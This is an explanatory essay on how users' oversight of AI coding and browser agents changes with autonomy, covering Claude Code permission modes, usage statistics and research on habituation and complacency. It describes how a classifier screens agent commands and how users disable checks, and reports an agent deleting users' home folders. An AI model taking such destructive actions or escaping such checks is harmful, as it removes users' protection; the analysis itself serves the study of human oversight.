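# How users' risk tolerance and oversight norms change as AI agents gain autonomy

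## What would it mean for users' risk tolerance or oversight norms to change?

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to run commands on a computer, edit files, send messages or buy things, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. Anyone who uses an agent has to decide which of its actions need a person's approval first, and the companies that sell agents have been changing which actions require it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that from 14 August new sessions of its programming agent on the Pro, Max and Team plans would stop asking users to approve each action unless they had chosen otherwise.

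Users may give agents more autonomy because their standards have changed, so that they accept more risk than they used to or think less supervision is proper. They may also do so with the same standards, because the agents have improved and the settings have changed. The statement "users give agents more autonomy" doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Autonomy is the easiest term to define. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define it as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without user involvement. They distinguish it from capability, which is how well the agent does on tests, and from agency, which depends on the tools it has. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has little agency and a lot of autonomy, while a very capable agent that must consult its user before every step has little autonomy.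 *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, adopts the same distinctions and adds that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. In practice, users can also change how autonomous an agent is through its settings.

### From approving every action to approving none

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, is a good example because its documentation is explicit. Suppose a programmer asks it to tidy up a project, and its next step is a command that deletes a folder of old results. What happens next depends on which of the settings Anthropic described in late 2026 is in use.

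In Manual mode, the agent stops and shows the programmer a permission prompt before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Before running a delete command, for example, it shows the command to the programmer, who answers yes or no.

Allow rules, which are standing instructions that a type of command may always run, reduce the number of prompts a user sees. A programmer with an allow rule for the delete command will generally get no prompt when the agent deletes any folder inside the project. Some rules permit more than they appear to. Anthropic treats a rule that allows any Python command as practically equivalent to one that allows every command (a short Python script can delete a folder, for example). Deny rules block commands instead, and Anthropic applies them in every mode.

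The "acceptEdits" mode lets the agent change files in the project without asking. It also auto-approves several common file commands, including deletion, so the agent would delete the old results without asking. A user who assumed from the name that the mode covered only edits would have agreed to more than she knew. This is a first reason to be careful about inferring a person's attitude to risk from the setting she has chosen.

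Under automated review, which Anthropic calls auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, screens the command instead of the programmer. By default, it blocks commands that would irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session began, and it allows ordinary file operations in the project. If a command would discard uncommitted work, the product first checks the project's version-control status and passes the result to the classifier. If the programmer has written that nothing should be deleted until she has looked at it, the classifier treats that as a reason to block, although the instruction can get lost when a long session's history is condensed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the permission prompts return.

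In "bypassPermissions" mode, which turns off almost all checks, the agent deletes the folder immediately. Anthropic tells users to use this mode only in isolated environments where the agent cannot damage the main system. By default, a few deletions still trigger a prompt, such as deleting the user's whole home directory. Users can turn off that last prompt too, with a variable whose name includes the words "even more dangerously skip permissions".

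These settings are only roughly ordered from more oversight to less. When a programmer enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends her broadest allow rules, so commands that used to run unchecked now go to the classifier. She sees fewer prompts, but more of the agent's actions are checked in some way, so counting prompts would wrongly suggest that oversight had decreased.

Such scales are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank made for operating undersea equipment remotely. Feng and colleagues base theirs on the role left to the user, and they name five roles. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help, so the agent deletes the folder only when she orders it. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over at any point. A consultant lets the agent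 lead but answers its questions, such as which results are worth keeping. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential, such as deleting the folder. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

By that strict definition, no setting in Claude Code makes the user an observer, since she can always type a correction or change the mode. But if she starts the agent and goes to lunch, she is an observer in practice. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers may similarly begin to rubber-stamp requests. They also point out that an agent that needs only one easy approval poses risks similar to those of an agent that needs none.

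### Why fewer checks need not mean more tolerance

Perceived risk is how likely and how bad a person thinks a failure would be. Risk tolerance is how much perceived risk the person accepts for a given benefit. A user might turn off approval prompts because either one changed, and it is hard to tell which.

Let p be the chance that a given deletion is harmful, L the time that the damage would cost, q the chance that a look at the prompt catches it, and c the time that the look takes. Checking pays if

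p × L × q > c

Suppose a wrongly deleted folder takes two hours to rebuild, so L is 7,200 seconds. The programmer catches half of the bad commands (q = 0.5) and spends 5 seconds on each prompt. If one deletion in 500 is harmful, each check saves her 7.2 seconds on average, which is more than the 5 seconds it takes. If a better model lowers the rate to one in 1,000, each check saves only 3.6 seconds, which is less than it takes. The break-even rate is one in 720. If she turns the prompts off when the rate falls below that, she has changed her behaviour but not her risk tolerance, because she still counts a second of expected loss as equal to a second of checking.

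To include her risk tolerance, we can multiply the left-hand side by a weight w for how much she minds the expected loss. So far w has been 1. Suppose the agent stays at one harmful deletion in 500, but she comes to mind the loss only half as much. The left-hand side is then 0.5 × 7.2, or 3.6 seconds again, and she again stops checking. Her settings file is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from the file alone whether the agent has become twice as safe or she has come to care half as much.

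Changes in the other terms can have the same effect. If she starts keeping backups and can restore the folder in ten minutes, a check at the old error rate saves only 0.6 seconds on average. If each prompt breaks her concentration and takes up 10 seconds of her time in total, checking isn't worthwhile even when it saves 7.2 seconds. She also acts on her own estimate of p, which may be too high or too low.

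The size of the loss matters too. If rebuilding a whole home directory would take thirty eight-hour days, a five-second check is worth making for any risk above one in 86,400. The same level of risk tolerance can therefore lead a person to let the agent delete project folders freely but require a prompt before it deletes the home directory.

This toy model treats each prompt as a separate decision. The result can differ when several tasks compete for a person's attention. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best monitoring strategy for people in a flight simulation where automation handles one of several tasks, and finds that the strategy doesn't depend on how reliable the automation is. So the conclusion that users should check a safer agent less holds when they can answer or skip each prompt on its own, but it needs a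 separate argument for someone watching six agents at once.

Habit is a further complication, because a person acting from habit isn't weighing anything. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and takes this as a sign that many of them click through by reflex, though it grants that most prompts probably concern safe commands. The figure alone is weak evidence of reflexive clicking. If one command in 500 is harmful, a perfectly attentive reviewer who refused only harmful commands would approve 99.8% of them. Reflexive clicking would lower q, the programmer's chance of catching a bad command. If q falls from 0.5 to 0.1, a five-second prompt saves her only 1.44 seconds on average. The prompt is then no longer worth the interruption, even though the agent is as dangerous as before and she may sincerely believe that she is as careful as ever.

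### When a practice is a norm

Everything so far concerns one person and her agent. A norm involves other people, and it can change even if each person's private attitude to risk stays the same.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has the most useful definition of a social norm. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (2014), she says people follow a social norm because they think that others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that others believe everyone should (a normative expectation). Their preference for complying depends on both beliefs and disappears without them.

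A programming team has a norm of reviewing an agent's deletions if its members expect one another to review them, believe their colleagues think they should, and review for those reasons. A programmer who checks because she once lost a week's work, and who would check whatever her colleagues did, is following a personal rule. Someone who checks because the employment contract requires it is following a formal rule. Bicchieri similarly distinguishes social from moral norms on the grounds that "everyone else does it" is a reasonable excuse for breaking a social norm but not a moral one.

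Bicchieri also argues that social norms develop where an individual's interest conflicts with the group's. Suppose two programmers share a codebase. Without a norm, each does best by skipping the checks while the other performs them, so neither checks, and both end up worse off than if both had. A norm adds sanctions, such as a sharp remark or a reputation for sloppiness, which make skipping unattractive as long as the other person checks. She shows that two outcomes are then stable, one where everyone follows the norm and one where nobody does. It seems to follow that a team could go from careful review to none without any member coming to care less about lost files, if they stopped expecting one another to check. It also follows that some users are unlikely to have a norm at all. If a person works alone and the agent can delete only her own files, nobody else has much reason to reproach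 her.

In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (1990), the psychologists Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren make a related distinction between descriptive norms, which are what most people do, and injunctive norms, which are what most people approve of. The two are easy to confuse because people usually approve of what is common. Bicchieri also notes an ingrained tendency to infer what ought to be from what is.

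Their experiment on littering separated what people approve of from what they see others do. The researchers left a handbill on the windscreen of each car in a hospital car park and watched what 139 returning visitors did with it. They had covered the floor in rubbish for some visitors and swept it clean for others. On the dirty floor 41% dropped the handbill, against 11% on the clean one. When a stranger working for the researchers had just dropped a handbill in plain view, which drew attention to the state of the floor, the gap widened to 54% against 6%. Disapproval of littering was widespread throughout, but the conditions differed in the evidence of what other people did and in whether anything had made the visitors notice it.

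The evidence for some of the finer details is weaker. In a second study, at an amusement park, Cialdini and colleagues found less littering on a path with one stray handbill than on a spotless one (10% versus 18%), but the difference was not statistically significant. FORRT's *Social Norms*, a teaching text from a group that promotes reproducible research, reports a 2021 replication which confirmed that the state of the surroundings matters and found that even one piece of litter can lead people to break the rule. The main result, which is the one relevant to agents, is that people can copy a common practice that they would still call wrong if asked. Counting how many users auto-approve therefore gives evidence about the descriptive norm, but learning about the injunctive norm requires asking users what they think others would say about auto-approving.

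### Five explanations for a rise in auto-approval

A rise in the share of sessions that run without permission prompts could have at least five causes, and several could operate at once.

1. The agent became safer. Harmful actions got rarer, users noticed, and the tolerance they always had now favours fewer checks.
2. Users became habituated. So many prompts came to nothing that people stopped reading them and then stopped wanting them, with no change in the agent or in anyone's idea of proper supervision.
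3. The norm changed. Users came to believe that their peers let such actions run and see nothing wrong with it, and on the strength of that belief they accept a risk that they would once have refused.
4. The default changed. Someone who has never opened the settings goes from Manual mode to automated review because the company altered the starting point. From version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, Anthropic made auto mode the built-in start for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.
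5. The mix of users changed. In Anthropic's own usage study, as The Decoder summarises it, new users fully auto-approve about 20% of sessions and experienced users more. Suppose that the experienced figure is 40%, and that experienced users go from running a quarter of all sessions to running three quarters. The overall rate then climbs from 25% to 35% although newcomers and veterans each behave exactly as they did before.

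## How much autonomy do users give agents, and how has that changed?

Most evidence on how people use agents comes from the companies that sell them, and Anthropic has published the most detail. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on interactive Claude Code sessions, which the company can follow from start to finish, and a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending a message) by agents that other companies have built on Claude. The tool calls cover thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't link them into sessions, so it doesn't know how experienced the user is.

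### Approvals, interruptions and long turns

Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approve, with no manual approvals, in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with about 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn starts with the user's message and ends when the agent finishes, asks something or is interrupted.) Anthropic interprets the two increases as a sign that experienced users supervise differently rather than less, which is a separate question from how much they let the agent do.

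Both comparisons are between newer and more experienced users during one autumn and winter. To track change over calendar time, Anthropic looks at how long turns last. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The median turn stayed near 45 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was relatively stable.

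Anthropic acknowledges that turn length is a loose measure of autonomy. Turns get longer when users attempt bigger tasks, but a faster model finishes the same task sooner. Anthropic's Fast Mode for Opus 4.6 generates text 2.5 times as fast, so 45 minutes of pure text generation would take 18 minutes, even though the user had delegated the same amount of work.

After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this may be because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people returning from the holidays may have swapped hobby projects for more narrowly defined work. The doubling alone could explain the drop. Suppose one in a thousand of established users' turns lasts over 45 minutes, and none of newcomers' turns do. If newcomers then account for half of all turns, only one turn in two thousand is that long, and the 99.9th percentile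 falls even though nobody has changed how they work. Similarly, many newcomers arriving in the autumn would have hidden some of the increase among established users.

Anthropic also argues that better models can't fully explain the autumn increase, because it was smooth and new releases should have produced jumps. This is weak evidence, since people need time to find out what a new model can do and the product around the model changes daily. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, describes the curve as rebounding with the release of Opus 4.6, which suggests that models matter.

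Anthropic concludes that users give its models less autonomy than the models can handle. It cites an estimate by METR, which measures AI capabilities, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But that estimate is for a 50% success rate, and users may be right to supervise an agent on tasks it fails half the time. Anthropic also acknowledges that the difficulty of a task and the running time of a turn aren't directly comparable.

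Among tool calls made by other companies' agents, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of those for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% of those for highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic had Claude judge both complexity and human involvement. When the researchers checked these judgments by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said no human was involved, but it sometimes reported a human where there was none, so both percentages are upper bounds.

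That error probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If the true rate were 67% for both kinds of task, and Claude made no such mistakes on the complex ones, it would have to see a non-existent human in about 61% of unattended simple calls to reach 87%, which is much more than "sometimes". But the gap isn't evidence of greater risk tolerance, because approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them, whatever the user thinks of the risk. Claude also judged only 0.8% of all the calls to be irreversible, so most of this autonomy seems to involve actions that someone could undo.

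### What users had done to their settings by June 2026

In its August post announcing the new default, Anthropic reported that by June, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one allow rule for shell commands by hand. Most of these rules were extremely broad. 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% allowed a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. If both figures are shares of all active users, only about 1.5% had kept to narrower rules.

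Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. Anyone who did so even once stays in this count, even if they have answered every prompt since. Allow rules also stay in the settings file until someone deletes them, so both percentages tend to rise as users spend more time with the product.

Anthropic reports that the share of users with a handmade allow rule was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. This growth could occur even if users were not becoming more willing to write rules. Suppose that no new users arrive and that each user without a rule has a 2% chance of writing one in any given week. When half of all users have no rule, the share with one grows by a percentage point a week, which matches the reported rate.

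The share of interactive sessions that started with the checks bypassed, 25%, is a better guide to current practice. Comparing it with the 20% and 40% from the earlier study cannot establish a trend, because those two rates average 25% if new users run three quarters of the sessions, as in the earlier example of a changing mix of users. The measures also differ. Users can switch modes after a session has begun, and by June some were using automated review instead.

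Some bypassed sessions put nothing valuable at risk. Anthropic recommends the mode for isolated environments but doesn't report how many of these sessions ran in them. Programmers do seem to care about the difference. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners who use agents. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment.

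### Other agents, and people who aren't programmers

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a check on Anthropic's figures from outside the company. It describes almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions that the Stanford team collected from open-source developers who had chosen to log their sessions publicly. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes, so most turns were again short and a few were very long. Users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, and this rate was stable over time. The stable rate is compatible with Anthropic's finding that interruptions increase with experience, because a steady supply of new users can hold the overall rate down.

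The two datasets differ on how often the agent stops by itself. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it. Baumann and colleagues found that it asks in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupt it, and they call the difference surprising. It may be due to different users or later versions of the product.

The clearest sign of change in the dataset is the share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the code the developer kept, which rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. But the developers in the dataset also changed. Between the April and September versions, the number of projects grew from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. Also, a programmer who lets an agent write all the code may still have approved every edit.

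OpenAI's records for its Codex agent show that people are giving it larger tasks. In *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, all affiliated with OpenAI, used a model to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual users sent at least one request estimated to take eight hours or more. In May 2026, 25.6% did. The estimates come from a 0.1% sample of individual accounts that let OpenAI train on their data.

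Because one such request is enough for a user to be counted, the measure also rises when people use Codex more. If one request in a thousand is that large, a user who sends 20 requests in a month has a 2% chance of sending at least one, and a user who sends 300 has a 26% chance. A fifteenfold increase in requests per user could account for the whole rise. A smaller increase would account for part of it, and the rest would be a real shift towards bigger tasks.

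Most people outside OpenAI still don't run several agents at once. In the week before 11 June, 63.9% of individual Codex users never had two running at the same time, whereas 28.6% of OpenAI's staff had five or more running at some point. A person running five agents can't watch each of them closely, but the figures don't cover how these users had set their agents' permissions.

Codex is growing faster among non-developers than among developers. The largest study of agent use by non-developers covers Comet, a Perplexity web browser with a built-in agent that can send emails, book flights and buy things. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025), a team from Harvard and Perplexity, analysed hundreds of millions of queries made between 9 July and 22 October 2025. They counted a query as agentic only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another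 application, which excluded ordinary web searches. Software engineers made up 14% of the agent's users. Personal use accounted for 55% of agentic queries, and shopping for 10%.

People who had access to Comet from the first day made nine times as many agentic queries, on average, as those who got access when it opened to everyone on 2 October. But Yang and colleagues count queries over the whole period, so the first group had up to 105 days to make them and the last group had up to 20. If everyone started as soon as they could, the first group made about 1.7 times as many queries per day. Even that difference may not be due to experience, because the first group consisted of subscribers to a $200-a-month plan and selected people from a waiting list, who were presumably keener than most.

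Comet also gives its users fewer decisions to make than Claude Code does. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents the technical and safety features of agents on the market, reports that Comet works on its own once started, whereas OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent requires approval for sensitive operations. Comet users mostly control the agent's autonomy by choosing whether to give it a task. The usage figures therefore show how often people delegate, but not whether they would approve the agent's actions if asked.

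*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment with people without a professional software background. As Salerno and colleagues summarise it, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, some of which went beyond what the user had requested. When participants could set standing rules in advance, they chose "ask" for most of them. Yet participants explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when they came up. One simulated day can't show a trend, but the results suggest that users who want to be asked don't necessarily examine each request closely.

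All of this evidence is also geographically limited. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) notes that existing usage studies focus on US-based platforms, with little evidence from Chinese or other non-US platforms.

### Does experience make people grant more autonomy?

Anthropic interprets the gradual rise in auto-approval, from 20% of sessions to over 40%, as a sign that users steadily gain trust. But only some users reach 750 sessions, and they may have been different from the start.

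Suppose 1,000 people start using the agent. From the first day, 200 auto-approve everything and 800 approve each action by hand, and nobody ever switches. The only other difference between the groups is that the auto-approvers are more likely to keep using the product.

| | At the start | Share who reach 750 sessions | Left at 750 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-approve | 200 | 90% | 180 |
| Approve by hand | 800 | 34% | 272 |
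| All users | 1,000 | 45% | 452 |

At the start, 20% auto-approve. At 750 sessions it is 180 out of 452, or about 40%, although nobody has touched a setting.

The particular retention rates don't matter, only the ratio between them. If auto-approvers begin as a share s of users and are r times as likely to reach 750 sessions, their share at that point is

s × r / (s × r + 1 − s)

If the share starts at 20% (s = 0.2), a retention ratio of 2.67 raises it to 40%. Retention rates of 4% and 1.5% would have the same effect as 90% and 34%. A ratio of 1.5 would raise the share only to 27%, and the remaining 13 points would have to come from people who actually changed.

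The share of auto-approvers could also rise gradually because people who approve by hand quit sooner. If they were 0.13 percentage points more likely than auto-approvers to quit after each session, the share of auto-approvers would reach 29% around session 375 and 40% at session 750. The curve would be as smooth as if everyone were slowly learning to trust the agent.

The experienced users in this study were probably unusual. Anthropic included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and it published the results on 18 February 2026. To reach 750 sessions in those 152 days, a person had to average almost five a day. Someone who joined on New Year's Day would have needed more than fifteen a day. The users at the far end of the curve must therefore be extremely heavy users, nearly all of whom joined in the autumn.

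It is less clear that these people were 2.67 times as likely to be auto-approvers from the start. Auto-approval makes it easier to run several sessions at once, so it could help someone reach 750. But people who auto-approve might also run fewer, longer sessions, or stop using the agent after it destroys something. Anthropic could largely settle the matter by reporting how often users who reached 750 sessions had auto-approved in their first 50. A rate of about 40% would mean that selection explains the curve, while about 20% would mean that the users changed.

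Even if the same people did auto-approve more over time, their risk tolerance may not have changed. Anthropic notes that Claude Code asked for approval by default during the study, so a newcomer who was happy to auto-approve still had to find the setting. The agent was also changing, and users may have had a better model by their 750th session than in their first. Comparing people who started in October with people who started in January, each when they were new, would help separate the effects. If the January newcomers auto-approved more, personal experience couldn't be the reason.

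Data from Anthropic's own staff provide some evidence that users intervene less as agents improve. From August to December 2025, their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled. People whose standards stayed the same would intervene less if an agent made fewer mistakes. However, Claude also judged the success rate, so it is not an independent measure of Claude Code's performance.

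Better models can't fully explain why people delegate more, though. Johnston and colleagues argue that if only capability mattered, usage would look similar wherever the same model is available. Instead, Codex produced 99.8% of the text that OpenAI's staff generated with Codex and ChatGPT combined, compared with 63.3% for users at other organisations and 16.5% for individuals. In OpenAI functions such as legal and recruiting, the share rose from about 20% to 75% within roughly a month in spring 2026, during an internal campaign that included training sessions. OpenAI is an unusual employer, and its staff have unlimited use of the models, but the speed of the change suggests that a workplace can alter how much people delegate much faster than individual experience would.

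The most direct evidence that individuals change comes from a survey by Salerno and colleagues, in which 33.6% of the 107 respondents said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. Survivorship can't explain this result, because respondents were describing a change in themselves. About a fifth (20.6%) said they approve requests by default, while 22.4% said they refuse blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time. The researchers recruited people through their own contacts and social media, so the percentages may not hold for programmers in general. They also suspect that the 33.6% figure is too low, because people had to report their own carelessness.

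## Why does a person check less after a run of good results?

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told developers in January 2026 that he had resolved not to give Codex, his company's programming agent, full access to his computer, but gave in after about two hours. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman admits he broke his own AI security rule*, he did so because "the agent seems to really do reasonable things", and he expected that other users were doing the same. He worried that because agents are so convenient and fail so rarely, people will gradually come to rely on them and hope for the best, although the failures may be catastrophic. He thought society could "sleepwalk" into a crisis this way, because nobody has yet built the security infrastructure that such agents need.

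This is a single anecdote from a man who sells agents, but it is useful because he had thought about the danger and made a rule, then dropped it after just two hours without trouble.

A short run of good results is strong evidence against common failures but almost no evidence about rare ones. Suppose a user who is worried about rare, serious harm sees Codex work for two hours without a problem, taking an action every ten seconds, or 720 in total. An agent that did serious harm once in 100 actions would have less than one chance in a thousand of getting through all 720 cleanly, so the user can safely rule that out. But an agent that did serious harm once in 10,000 actions would get through 93% of the time, and one that did so once in 100,000 actions would get through 99% of the time, so the two good hours barely help the user tell these two agents apart.

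### What a clean record can teach

The most charitable explanation for checking less is that people learn how often the agent fails. A new user doesn't know this rate, and each harmless action gives her reason to think it is lower than she feared. Her estimate of p, the chance that an action is harmful, falls until checking no longer seems worth the effort.

However, one user's experience is a noisy measure of an agent's reliability. If an agent fails once in 1,000 actions, the chance that a user sees no failure in the first 500 is 0.999^500, or about 61%. The other 39% of users see at least one failure, even though they have the same agent.

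To work out what a spotless record rules out, statisticians look for the failure rate at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. For n clean actions, that means solving

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which gives p of roughly 3/n. After 500 clean actions the upper bound is about one failure in 167. It takes about 3,000 clean actions to bring the bound down to one in 1,000.

A sensible user doesn't have to wait for that bound, though. She can use her best estimate of the failure rate to decide whether a check is worth five seconds. If she starts out thinking every possible rate is equally likely, her best estimate after n clean actions is 1/(n + 2). In the earlier example of the project folder, a check was worth making at any failure rate above one in 720, so she should stop checking after 719 clean deletions. But if the agent's true rate is one in 500, about 24% of users will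 get 719 clean deletions in a row and stop while checks are still worth making. These users have reasoned correctly from a lucky sample, so trusting an agent too much doesn't by itself show that a user is biased.

The same reasoning fails for very large losses. A check on deleting the whole home directory was worth making at any risk above one in 86,400. Nobody will watch an agent perform that many such deletions, so a user who drops the check needs other evidence, such as published failure rates. According to *Будьте осторожны*, a Russian-language news report from 24tv.ua, in July 2026 Codex wiped the home folders of some users who had given it full access with automated review off, and OpenAI called such cases very rare.

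An agent's record also tends to look cleaner than it is. If a user catches half of the harmful actions, an agent that fails once in 500 actions seems to fail once in 1,000, at least until she discovers the damage she missed. Once she stops checking, she learns only from obvious damage. She also can't infer much from 500 harmless text edits about the agent's first attempt to move a database, or about the model that replaces it next month.

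In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied how 240 American adults revised their beliefs about a simulated AI assistant. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers so that it was right 30% of the time at spotting grammatical errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Each participant did ten rounds of every task. In each round they either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right.

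Biswas and colleagues compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard account of how far evidence should move a belief. The right step depends on how firmly someone holds the belief to begin with, so they asked participants in advance what they would think after one correct or one incorrect answer. If a belief m has the weight of n₀ earlier observations, then result number t should move it by

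(f − m) / (n₀ + t)

where f is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who is 70% confident, with the weight of nine earlier answers behind that belief, should become 7 points less confident after a first wrong answer and 3 points more confident after a first correct one. Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the rule prescribes.

Underreaction to evidence fits poorly with the idea that good results quickly lull people into trusting a system. People who underreact should keep checking for longer than the record warrants if they started out suspicious, but will be too slow to become wary if they started out trusting. Starting beliefs therefore matter a good deal, especially since participants handed over more decisions when they thought the AI was more accurate.

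Confidence in the AI also carried over between tasks. A participant who finished one task 10 points more confident began the next about 3 points more confident. Biswas and colleagues consider this irrational, arguing that an ideal user would start each task afresh. That standard seems too strict, because a system that plans trips well may also be better than average at other things. Carry-over is riskier with agents, because a long run of harmless edits could make a user more relaxed about deletions.

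The experiment doesn't show how much people check when failures are rare. Even in the task where the AI did best, it was wrong once in ten rounds, and participants always found out. A user of a good coding agent may go months without a failure and then not notice one.

### Failures too rare to have been seen

*Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004) reports the classic experiment on rare events. Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev asked 100 students to choose between pairs of gambles. Half of the students read the odds. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid, before making a single choice that counted.

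One of the problems resembles the choice between answering every permission prompt and letting the agent run. Participants could lose 3 points for certain or take a one-in-ten chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points. It was taken by 36% of those who had read the odds and 72% of those who had learned about it by pressing buttons. Only about 25 people in each group faced this problem, but the other five problems also fitted the pattern that people give rare events less weight when they learn about them from experience.

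Much of this may be due to small samples. Participants typically pressed the buttons about 15 times. Someone who pressed the risky button seven times had a 48% chance of never seeing the large loss, so many participants chose the gamble without ever having seen that loss. Fox and Hadar made this argument in *"Decisions from Experience" = Sampling Error + Prospect Theory* (2006). In *The Description–Experience Gap in Risky Choice* (2008), Hau, Pleskac and colleagues had people draw much larger samples, and the gap shrank but did not disappear. Hertwig and colleagues also found that people's choices reflected their later draws more than their earlier ones, which is a mistake when the odds never change.

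A user who is learning from good results thinks "I haven't seen it fail yet", while a user who is underweighting the risk thinks "it doesn't fail". The learner's estimate of 1/(n + 2) never reaches zero, so the expected saving from a check, p × L × q, can still be large when the loss L is large. If a user treats the failure as impossible, the product is zero whatever the loss, and she will drop the check on her home directory along with the check on the old results.

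In a survey of programmers by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 56.1% said they would never give an agent administrator access to the machine. If the answers are accurate, this is roughly how people would behave if they were learning sensibly. Altman, by his own account, made no distinction between kinds of request when he gave Codex full access.

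### Prompts that nobody reads any more

Habituation can reduce checking even if the user's estimate of the risk doesn't change. In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues had people respond to the same pop-up dialog repeatedly and then changed its text. People who had seen the dialog many times were about a third as likely to respond to the change as people who had seen it only a few times. This decline did not occur with two designs that made people interact with the part of the dialog that changed.

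That task was artificial, but there is also evidence from ordinary phone use. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed people for three weeks as they installed apps and saw warnings about the permissions those apps requested. People heeded the warnings much less by the end, but the decline was considerably smaller for users whose warnings kept changing in appearance. In a separate experiment with brain scans and eye tracking, the same researchers found that attention to warnings fell over a working week but partly recovered between days.

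Learning doesn't explain these details very well. If people had concluded that the warnings were unimportant, a new colour, a new layout or a night's sleep shouldn't have changed their minds.

Habituation saves effort when the ignored signal never matters. A user who has answered a hundred prompts about harmless commands loses nothing by skimming the next one if it is also harmless, but she has also become less attentive to a prompt that proposes to delete her files. One programmer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues recalled worrying about permissions at first, but said "it's asking for similar permissions. So after that, I stopped caring". We can't tell from the interview whether this programmer would have noticed a different kind of request.

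Habituation requires a repeated signal, and a user who has switched on auto-approve gets none. She has to watch the agent instead, so research on complacency is more relevant to her. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers steer and manage fuel in a flight simulator while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The system sometimes missed a fault, which the volunteers were supposed to catch. They caught about 33% of these faults when the system's reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it alternated between high and low. In a further experiment, volunteers whose only task was to monitor the gauges monitored them well.

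Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this and later work in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices, that simple practice doesn't eliminate it, and that it appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. A programmer who runs five agents at once is therefore a more worrying case than one who watches a single agent.

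Missed failures alone don't prove complacency. Someone with several tasks has to look away from each at times, so even the best schedule of checks will miss some failures. To call a person complacent, researchers need to show that she checked the automation less often than that schedule required. A low detection rate shows only that her supervision wasn't working, and the cause may be the way her job was set up.

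### Liking the product

A last explanation is that an agent's benefits, rather than its record, may make it seem less risky. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) gave people information about either the benefits or the risks of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. People who read that a technology's benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of its risks, although they had read nothing new about risks. In another experiment, people who had to answer quickly showed a stronger tendency to rate beneficial technologies as safe and risky ones as useless. The researchers propose that people base both judgments on a general feeling of liking or disliking. Efendić and colleagues (2022) replicated the main effect with 1,552 participants in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*.

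Someone whose agent has just saved her an afternoon could easily infer that the agent is also safe. That inference isn't always a mistake, because a more competent agent may both finish more work and delete fewer things by accident. But speed and convenience are poor evidence of safety, and a user who treats them as evidence counts the same benefit twice, once as usefulness and again as lower risk.

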